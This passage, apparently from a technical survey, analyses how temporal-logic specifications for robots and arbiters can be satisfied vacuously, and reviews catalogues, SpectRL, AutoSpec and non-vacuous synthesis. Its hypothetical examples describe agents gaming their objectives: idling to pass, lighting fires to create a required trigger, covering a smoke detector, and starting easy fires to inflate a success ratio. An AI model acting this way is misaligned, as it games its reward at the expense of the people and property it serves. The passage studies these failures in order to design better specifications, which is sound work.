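The table gives satisfaction probabilities on the risky floor for a robot that idles and for one that presses once, delivers and parks. F≤k φ means that φ holds within the next k steps. The deadlines allow three steps after the press, and we assume that one successful run in ten takes longer.

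| Formula | Idling | One delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G(req → F del) ∧ G ¬crash (the original) | 1 | 0.95 |
| F req ∧ G(req → F del) ∧ G ¬crash | 0 | 0.95 |
| GF req ∧ G(req → F del) ∧ G ¬crash | 0 | 0 |
| G(req → F del) ∧ (¬crash U del) | 0 | 0.95 |
| F del ∧ G ¬crash | 0 | 0.95 |
| G(req → F≤3 del) ∧ G ¬crash | 1 | 0.855 |
| F≤4 del ∧ G ¬crash | 0 | 0.855 |
| G(req → F del) ∧ (¬del W req) ∧ G ¬crash | 1 | 0.95 |

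Adding F req, which requires at least one press, lowers the score for idling from 1 to 0 and leaves the score for delivering at 0.95. If the robot presses on a share q of shifts and delivers after a share r of presses, the satisfaction probability is now qr instead of 1 − q(1 − r), so it rises with both q and r. For the beginner that presses on half its shifts and delivers after one press in ten, the score now rises at a rate of 0.1 with q and 0.5 with r, so the robot gains more by learning to drive than by pressing more often. However, success becomes rare early in training. The beginner satisfies the new formula on 5% of shifts, compared with 55% for the original.

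The formula F req requires only one press. If ten parcels are waiting, a robot that delivers one and parks scores 0.95, while one that delivers all ten at the same risk per run scores 0.60. The robot could also satisfy the response formula by pressing ten times and then delivering a single parcel. According to *Response Property Pattern*, an entry in an online catalogue of common specifications, such a formula doesn't require each cause to have its own effect.

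GF req requires the robot to keep pressing forever, which suits repeated work on a safe floor in an endless run. In that setting, idling and parking after one delivery both score 0, and delivering forever scores 1. But the robot could still press a thousand times for each delivery. On the risky floor, a robot that keeps setting out will eventually crash, so every policy scores 0. On a finite shift, GF req requires a press at the last step, when no time remains to deliver.

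Counting deliveries works better for a shift with ten parcels. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) gives a template for "at least n times", which for two deliveries is F(del ∧ X F del). With ten nested deliveries, a robot that delivers all ten parcels scores 0.60, and a robot that idles or delivers only one scores 0. However, delivering nine parcels scores no better than delivering none. If a parcel is missing, the robot can satisfy the formula only by making another parcel count twice.

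¬crash U del requires a delivery but permits crashes afterwards. The response clause then matters only for presses after the first delivery, and the robot can avoid those by not pressing again. The owners could instead prohibit crashes during each run with G(req → (¬crash U del)). Of the 555 formulas that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected for *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, 41 were of this kind, which they call constrained response. But this formula is conditional on req, so idling again scores 1 unless the owners also add F req.

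F del states the goal directly and is the simplest repair when there is one parcel to deliver. It doesn't mention the button, so if customers make requests, the robot can satisfy it by delivering before anyone asks and ignoring every request afterwards. Keeping the response clause alongside F del prevents this.

A deadline helps only if it is counted from the start of the shift. If it is counted from the press, idling still scores 1, and pressing becomes less attractive because the robot now also fails if it delivers late. Under either deadline, a robot that is already late gains nothing by completing the delivery.

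The last row adds a *precedence* clause, which prohibits a delivery before the first request. This would rule out a robot that sets out on a timer, but a robot that never delivers also satisfies the clause. Menghi and colleagues' Bound Reaction pattern, G(p₁ ↔ p₂), requires an action exactly when an event occurs, so it is also true if neither ever happens.

### When the formula asks for the trigger

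F req is suitable when the owners want the robot to press the button. Suppose instead that only customers should press it, and they do so on half of shifts. Under F req, a robot that serves every customer scores 0.475. If it also presses the button whenever no customer does, it scores 0.95. Combining F del with the precedence clause has the same effect, because it requires a delivery with a request before it.

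This is a serious problem when the trigger is harmful. Suppose a robot must put out fires, and its designer worries that it will satisfy G(fire → F extinguished) without learning to do so. Adding F fire removes the vacuous satisfaction, but the formula then requires a fire, which the robot must start if none occurs on its own. The table assumes that a fire starts by itself on 1% of shifts and that the robot puts out 90% of fires.

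| Formula | Waits for fires | Lights one if none starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G(fire → F extinguished) | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| F fire ∧ G(fire → F extinguished) | 0.009 | 0.9 |

A strong until can also require a trigger to occur, though the requirement is harder to see. Menghi and colleagues' Wait pattern, for a robot that should stay in one place until something happens, is l₁ U p. If a robot must stay in its dock until the fire alarm sounds, this formula is violated when the alarm never sounds, so the robot has a reason to set it off. The weak until, docked W alarm, doesn't require the alarm to sound.

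Dwyer and colleagues' precedence template avoids this problem because it applies only if the later event occurs. The catalogue in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) uses the strong until for "avoid until", which is the right choice if the designer wants the awaited event to happen, as with a delivery.

### Training for triggers nobody wants

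Alternatively, the environment can cause the trigger. If a simulator starts a fire in half of the training episodes, a robot that ignores fires scores 0.5 under the original fire formula, and one that puts out 90% of them scores 0.95. Lighting extra fires would only lower its score. The robot can still exploit the label if the proposition "fire" comes from a smoke detector, because covering the detector raises the score to 1.

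The robot can also learn the wrong habits from simulated fires. If the fires always start in the kitchen, it may not learn to look elsewhere. It may also wait beside the extinguisher instead of working if simulated fires are fifty times as common as real ones.

The formula can also require the robot to go where the trigger might occur. Menghi and colleagues describe a supermarket robot that patrols four locations and reports missing items. If it meets a person where the water is stocked, it must help them put out new supplies. The patrol clause prevents the robot from avoiding this work by staying away, but it doesn't require anyone to be there, so the robot could still time its visits for when the aisle is empty.

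A *conditional probability requirement* applies only to runs in which the trigger happens. For example, the robot might have to put out the fire on at least 90% of shifts with a fire. This percentage is undefined if the robot prevents every fire, so the designer must decide how to treat that case. Counting it as a pass makes sense for fires, but for the parcel formula it would let the idle robot pass again.

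The agent can also raise the ratio by creating triggers that it can easily handle. Suppose fires start by themselves on 1% of shifts and the robot puts out half of them. If it also lights a wastebasket on another 9% of shifts and always puts it out, its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.095/0.10 = 0.95. The designer could prevent this by counting only fires that the simulator started.

We can rewrite the 90% requirement as a constraint that the expected reward must not be negative. The reward for a shift is 0.1 if the robot puts out a fire, −0.9 if a fire goes unextinguished, and 0 if there is no fire. This should remain a constraint, because if the robot maximised the reward and could put out 95% of fires, it would gain 0.05 on average for each fire and would again have a reason to start them.

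If episodes start with a fire already burning, the robot cannot choose which situations trigger the requirement to respond. The designer can then require a minimum success rate from each starting state. The automaton must start in the state where a response is due, because otherwise the formula would not require the robot to respond to the fire. The chosen starting states may be easier than real ones, for instance if the robot always starts near the extinguisher.

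Passing these tests doesn't show what the robot does on an ordinary shift, so the parcel robot's owners would still need F req or F del. For unwanted triggers, synthesis methods can require that the trigger remain possible without requiring it to occur.

### What the catalogues contain

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields including hardware, avionics and databases, and matched 92% of them to a small set of patterns. The response pattern was the most common, with 245 examples. Only 12 specifications required an event to occur at some point in the whole execution, and another 13 required one to occur infinitely often.

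Another 14 required an event within a limited part of the execution, such as between two other events. These can also hold trivially if the events that mark out that part never occur. Most of the collected formulas were for systems whose requests come from outside, so response formulas are less risky there than for a robot that makes its own requests by pressing a button.

Formulas for robots are also mostly conditional. Menghi and colleagues derived 22 patterns from the robotics literature and compared them with 1,216 LTL formulas from applications written in Spectra, a robot development environment. They counted 889 formulas (73%) that matched a single trigger pattern or a variant of one, and 52 that matched Visit, which requires the robot to reach certain places. They counted each formula separately, so another formula in the same application may require the trigger to occur.

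A catalogue also doesn't show which pattern the owners mean. Two of the researchers independently chose patterns for 436 requirements written in ordinary language, of which 370 were expressible. They chose the same patterns for 112 of those 370. At least one of them found another 102 ambiguous, and they chose different patterns for the remaining 156 without either noticing an ambiguity.

In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must visit two offices again and again, visit the break room at least once, and stay out of the conference room when it is busy. The visits are unconditional and only the prohibition has a condition, so a robot that stays where it started fails the specification.

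Declarative process mining searches records of business processes for rules such as "an invoice follows every order". The order is the rule's *activation*, and mining tools often ignore records without an activation when they measure support for the rule. This works well for records of past events. For a learning agent, ignoring runs without an activation amounts to a requirement on the probability of satisfying the rule given an activation, and the agent can influence which runs count.

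### SpectRL

SpectRL is a specification language designed for reinforcement learning. Its formulas have four forms, as *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) sets out:

- "achieve b" requires the agent to reach a state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" requires it to satisfy φ while staying in states where b is true.
- "φ₁; φ₂" requires it to satisfy φ₁ and then φ₂.
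- "φ₁ or φ₂" requires it to satisfy at least one of the two.

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) gives the example "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)". The agent must reach q and then p while avoiding the obstacle O and not running out of fuel.

SpectRL has no operator for "whenever", and every formula contains at least one "achieve", so an idle agent fails unless its starting state already meets the goal. The parcel task becomes "achieve del ensuring ¬crash", for which idling scores 0 and delivering scores 0.95. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), "ensuring" covers every step of a finite stretch of the run. If that stretch ends at the delivery, later crashes don't count, as with ¬crash U del.

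A designer can still write a trivial task in SpectRL. If "end" labels the end of the shift, "achieve end ensuring ¬req" rewards a robot for never pressing the button. If the specification offers a choice between this task and a risky delivery, using "or", the robot will choose to idle. SpectRL also has no direct way to require a response to every request in an endless run.

### AutoSpec

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) presents AutoSpec, which rewrites SpectRL formulas that an agent has trouble learning. AutoSpec represents a formula as a graph in which each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another without leaving a safe area. When the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec tries the procedures SeqRefine, AddRefine, PastRefine and OrRefine, in that order. The table lists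 the two parts of SeqRefine separately, with results from small navigation tests.

| Procedure | Change to the task | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqRefine (target) | Keeps the part of the target that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine (safe area) | Excludes places where runs became unsafe | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint from the middle of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
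| PastRefine | Keeps starting points from which runs succeeded | 40% | 80% |
| OrRefine | Adds a route through another region | 0% on the direct route | not given |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original. In an environment with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from near 0% to about 60% with a learning algorithm called DiRL. It failed with another algorithm, LSTS, because AutoSpec needs successful runs and LSTS produced none on some edges.

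These refinements are meant to make tasks easier to learn, and the proof doesn't rule out trivial satisfaction. Adding F req to the parcel formula is a refinement by this definition, but so is replacing the formula with G ¬req ∧ G ¬crash, which prohibits the robot from ever pressing. AutoSpec also refines a formula only when success is low, so even if it could process the parcel formula, it wouldn't refine it for the idle robot, which always succeeds.

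AutoSpec can correct a shortcut that makes a later part of the task fail. In one example, an agent must pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, but part of that region is a trap it can't leave. Entering the trap satisfies the first part of the task and makes the second impossible. AutoSpec detects the failures on the second part and removes the trap from the middle region. If the shortcut occurred in the last part, no later failure would reveal it.

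### Do these patterns change what agents learn?

The experiments in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* compare G ¬bomb with G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. The agents learn from recorded runs by predicting what comes next, and a weight α sets how much the formula counts in training.

With a Decision Transformer and a weight of α = 0.6, agents trained on either formula avoided every bomb but never reached a goal. Adding F goal revealed this failure but didn't fix it. At α = 0.8, agents trained on either formula reached a goal in every episode, so the improvement didn't require the F goal clause.

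The results for another model, the Trajectory Transformer, suggest a small effect.

| Training | α | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No formula | 0 | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| G ¬bomb | 0.8 | 2.7% | 47.0% |
| G ¬bomb ∧ F goal | 0.1 | 4.7% | 65.0% |

The agent trained on G ¬bomb satisfied it in 49.9% of episodes, but at least 94% of those successes didn't include reaching a goal. The agent trained with F goal reached the goal more often but also hit more bombs. We can't attribute these differences to the formula alone, because the two agents used different weights and the study trained each configuration only three times.

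Bacchiani's FrozenLake experiments give clearer evidence for requiring a trigger. Most agents trained with the sparse reward avoided the act square when visiting it was optional, but all of them visited it when the objective required a visit. Bacchiani doesn't say whether that objective still required a visit to reset after act, so the result shows that agents can learn to produce a required trigger, but not that they also learn the response.

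## Synthesising systems that satisfy a formula non-vacuously

Adding F req to the parcel formula works only if the designer already knows which clause is missing. Another option is to keep the formula and have the algorithm that builds the controller avoid vacuous solutions. In *Vacuity in synthesis*, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021) describe such an algorithm, which they first presented in 2017. They conjecture that a system that satisfies its specification non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what the user wants.

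### The arbiter that ignores requests

Their main example is an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. The clients control the request signals r₁ and r₂, and the arbiter controls the grant signals g₁ and g₂. The specification requires a grant after every request and prohibits granting both clients at once:

G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂) ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂).

The smallest system their tool finds has two states. It grants clients 1 and 2 in turn forever, starting with client 1, whether or not they request it. Like the robot sent out by an hourly timer, it satisfies the response formulas vacuously, because GF g₁ and GF g₂ both hold.

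The arbiter does work that nobody requested, which is the opposite fault to that of the parcel robot in its dock. The arbiter can't avoid its triggers, because the clients control them.

The next system the tool produces grants client 1 forever on some inputs and client 2 forever on others. Neither GF g₁ nor GF g₂ holds any longer, so the system passes the vacuity test. But if neither client ever makes a request, it keeps granting client 2.

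### Why LTL can't require a witness

To rule out the alternating arbiter, the designer has to require an interesting witness for each request signal, which is a trace on which that client's grants eventually stop. LTL can't express this because a system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its traces do, so the formula can't require a certain kind of trace to exist. Adding FG ¬g₁ would require client 1's grants to stop on every trace, which is impossible if the client keeps sending requests.

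A more ingenious LTL formula wouldn't work either. Consider three arbiters with a single client, all of which grant at the first step:

- Arbiter A grants at every step.
- Arbiter B grants at every step if the client asks at the first step. Otherwise, it grants only on request from then on.
- Arbiter C grants at every step if the client does not ask at the first step. Otherwise, it grants only on request from then on.

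B and C each have a witness because their grants can stop, but A has none. Every trace of A is also a trace of B or C, depending on what the client does at the first step, so A satisfies any LTL formula that both B and C satisfy.

Bloem and colleagues therefore use a small part of CTL*, where A means "on every trace" and E means "on some trace". If φ₁, …, φₙ are the strengthenings of φ, the system must satisfy

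A φ ∧ E ¬φ₁ ∧ … ∧ E ¬φₙ.

On the safe floor, this rules out the idle parcel robot. If nothing outside the robot varies, its controller has only one trace, which must contain every witness. The robot therefore has to press at least once, deliver after every press and eventually stop delivering.

On the risky floor, no controller meets the requirement. Any press might lead to a crash, so only a robot that never presses satisfies the parcel formula on every trace, and that robot has no witness for del. Ordinary synthesis would return an idle robot, whereas non-vacuous synthesis would find no controller, which would at least alert the owners to the problem.

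### How the algorithm finds a system

The method extends *bounded synthesis*, which fixes the number of states and treats the system's transitions and outputs as unknowns. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, then fills them in. The constraints for "every trace satisfies φ" work as follows:

1. Translate ¬φ into an automaton. A trace violates φ if the automaton can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it.
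2. Combine the system with this automaton, so that each combined state consists of a system state and an automaton state.
3. Require the solver to assign a number, called a rank, to every reachable combined state. The rank must rise on each step out of an accepting state and must never fall.

A loop through an accepting state would have to raise the rank and also return it to its starting value, which is impossible. The solver can therefore assign the ranks only if no such loop exists, which means no trace violates φ.

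For each witness, the solver has to find one suitable trace instead of checking them all. It translates the witness formula into an automaton and marks a path through the combined states of the system and the automaton. Each witness needs its own ranking function, and the rank must fall at every step along the path until the path reaches an accepting state, after which the rank can take any value. Since the rank can't fall forever, the path must keep returning to accepting states, so the marked trace satisfies the witness formula.

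These extra constraints don't change the asymptotic complexity, but they can make the search much slower in practice. Bloem and colleagues ran both methods on 164 specifications with a one-hour limit. Ordinary bounded synthesis found a system for 85 of them. Non-vacuous synthesis took more than twice as long on 55 of these, including 21 where it took between 20 and 1,000 times as long, and ran out of time on another three.

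A designer can also write the existential requirements by hand. Khalimov and Bloem (2017), in *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗*, extended the method to all of CTL*. They required their two-client arbiter to have a trace with no grants, and to be able to reach a state without grants from every reachable state. Without these requirements, the tool could return an arbiter that starts with no grant and then always grants one client or the other. With them, it found a suitable arbiter in one second. The second requirement is stronger than requiring a single witness, because the arbiter must always be able to stop granting.

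*GR(1)\** (Amram, Maoz and Pistiner, 2021) adds existential guarantees to GR(1), the fragment that many synthesis tools use. Its algorithms have the same time complexity as those for ordinary GR(1).

### Comparing systems by their witnesses

Requiring one witness is a weak condition, because the controller can still be idle in other runs. Suppose the parcel robot on the safe floor can see whether it is raining. A controller that presses and delivers if it rains at the first step, and otherwise stays in the dock, has all the witnesses it needs.

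Bloem and colleagues compare systems by the input sequences on which they produce witnesses. A system is *less vacuous* than another if it produces a witness on every input sequence where the other does, and on at least one more. For example, a robot that delivers in any weather is less vacuous than one that delivers only in the rain. If there are several witness formulas, the less vacuous system must do at least as well on each and better on at least one.

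Their tool can improve a system by having the solver search repeatedly for a less vacuous one, until none exists within the size limit. For the two-client arbiter, this produced a system with at most four states in which each client's grants stop once that client stops making requests, and no correct arbiter of any size is less vacuous.

Other specifications may have no single best system, as these examples from the paper show.

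| Specification | Witnesses | Least vacuous systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G(r → F g) | Grants eventually stop | Several, all equivalent |
| (r → X g₁) ∧ (r → X g₂) ∧ X(g₁ ∨ g₂) | No g₁ at the next step; no g₂ at the next step | Two that cannot be ranked |
| G r → F g | No grant ever | None |

For G(r → F g), a least vacuous system stops granting whenever the requests stop. Bloem and colleagues give two such systems. If there are no requests, one never grants and the other grants once at the start. They rank equally because the order depends only on whether grants eventually stop. A robot that makes a hundred deliveries for every button press would also qualify.

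In the second example, a request at the first step requires the system to give both grants, g₁ and g₂, at the next step. Without a request, the system must still give at least one, so it can withhold only g₁ or only g₂. Each choice produces a witness that the other lacks, so neither resulting system is less vacuous than the other. No system can produce both witnesses, so neither is fully non-vacuous.

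The third specification requires the robot to deliver eventually if the customer holds the button down forever. If the customer lets go, the robot need not come. A robot that waits ten steps before setting out is less vacuous than one that waits nine, because it avoids an unnecessary trip when the customer lets go at the tenth step. For every correct robot there is a less vacuous one that waits longer, but a robot that waits forever violates the formula. With a fixed number of states there are only finitely many systems, so a least vacuous one exists at each size that allows a correct system, though a customer would probably not prefer the robot that waits longest.

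### Three incomplete specifications

To test the conjecture, Bloem and colleagues deleted some of the clauses from three complete arbiter specifications. They then ran non-vacuous synthesis on what remained and checked the results against the complete specifications.

| Arbiter | What the deleted clauses ruled out | Steps to a system that meets the full specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Next", which grants one step after a request | Grants without a request | 3 |
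| "Full", which eventually grants each request | Unnecessary grants | 4 |
| "Pnueli", which keeps a grant on while the request lasts | Keeping a grant on forever | 1 |

All three attempts succeeded, but none produced the same system as synthesis from the complete specification. The paper stresses that success isn't guaranteed in general.

The three tests also favour the method, because every deleted clause limited unnecessary grants, and looking for traces on which the requests matter pushes the arbiter towards fewer grants. The method might not recover other kinds of clause. If the designer forgot to prohibit simultaneous grants, an arbiter could serve both clients at once whenever both asked, stop serving them when they stopped asking, and still be least vacuous.

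Even for unnecessary grants, the order doesn't fully explain the success. In the "next" arbiter, replacing r₁ with true in G(r₁ → X g₁) requires a grant at every step after the first, so one later step without a grant is enough for a witness. An arbiter that withheld a single unnecessary grant and afterwards granted client 1 whenever nobody asked would produce witnesses for this clause on as many inputs as an arbiter that never grants without a request. The limit on the number of states may have helped to exclude such systems.

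The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the conjecture, namely that the method can recover a forgotten "only when asked" rule in small arbiters. In the experiments, the results could be checked against a complete specification. A designer without one has to inspect each system and decide when to stop. Bloem and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work because they know of nobody in industry who writes specifications for synthesis.

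### What would transfer to a stochastic policy

Synthesis can use the strengthenings and witness formulas unchanged, because a program can check them on any single trace. The requirement that a witness exist needs more care, because a robot that presses the button only once in a million shifts meets it, as does any robot that still explores at random.

Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study strategies that must satisfy some conditions on every trace and others with probability 1, with nonzero probability, or on at least one trace. A strategy can therefore be required to satisfy a formula on every trace while keeping possible the traces that witness non-vacuous satisfaction. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is in NP ∩ coNP, and takes polynomial time if the formula need only hold with probability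 1. These bounds assume that the formulas are given as automata, which can be much larger than the LTL formulas they are translated from.

If the customer holding the button lets go with probability 0.1 at each step, the probability of holding it forever is 0. A robot that never comes then satisfies G r → F g with probability 1, but not on every trace, because it violates the formula if the customer never lets go.

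A witness can also exist but have probability 0. If client 1 makes requests at random forever, then with probability 1 any arbiter that answers them keeps granting forever. The trace on which the requests stop is still possible, but requiring it to have nonzero probability would rule out every correct arbiter. Finite shifts avoid this problem if a shift without requests has nonzero probability.

A designer can instead set a minimum probability for non-vacuous satisfaction. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives algorithms that decide whether one strategy can satisfy several LTL formulas, each with its own minimum probability. Suppose the parcel robot on the risky floor must satisfy its formula with probability at least 0.99, and must press and deliver with probability at least 0.15. It can do both by pressing on 16% to 20% of shifts, chosen at random. If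 the owners require deliveries with probability at least 0.5, no strategy can meet both requirements. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (2026) continues the research on such combinations.

These methods need a model of the environment. A learning agent without one could instead receive a bonus for each trace that satisfies the formula and contains a witness for del. The bonus has to outweigh the risk of failure, so an unskilled agent would need a far larger bonus than a skilled one.

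The same bonus would reward a firefighting robot for starting fires. The vacuity order is also harder to transfer when a learner can influence its triggers, because the order compares two systems on the same inputs. That comparison still makes sense if customers press the button regardless of what the robot does. If the robot influences the customers, two policies will face different requests, and the designer can compare only their overall probabilities.

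No published method appears to build or train a stochastic policy specifically to be non-vacuous. Bacchiani comes closest with the linear program that computes the environmental floor. Its solution specifies how often each action occurs in each state, so an engineer could turn it into a policy with nearly the lowest possible conditional vacuity. Bacchiani uses the program only as a baseline for judging policies trained in other ways. He recommends retraining policies to exercise the clause but gives no procedure for doing so.
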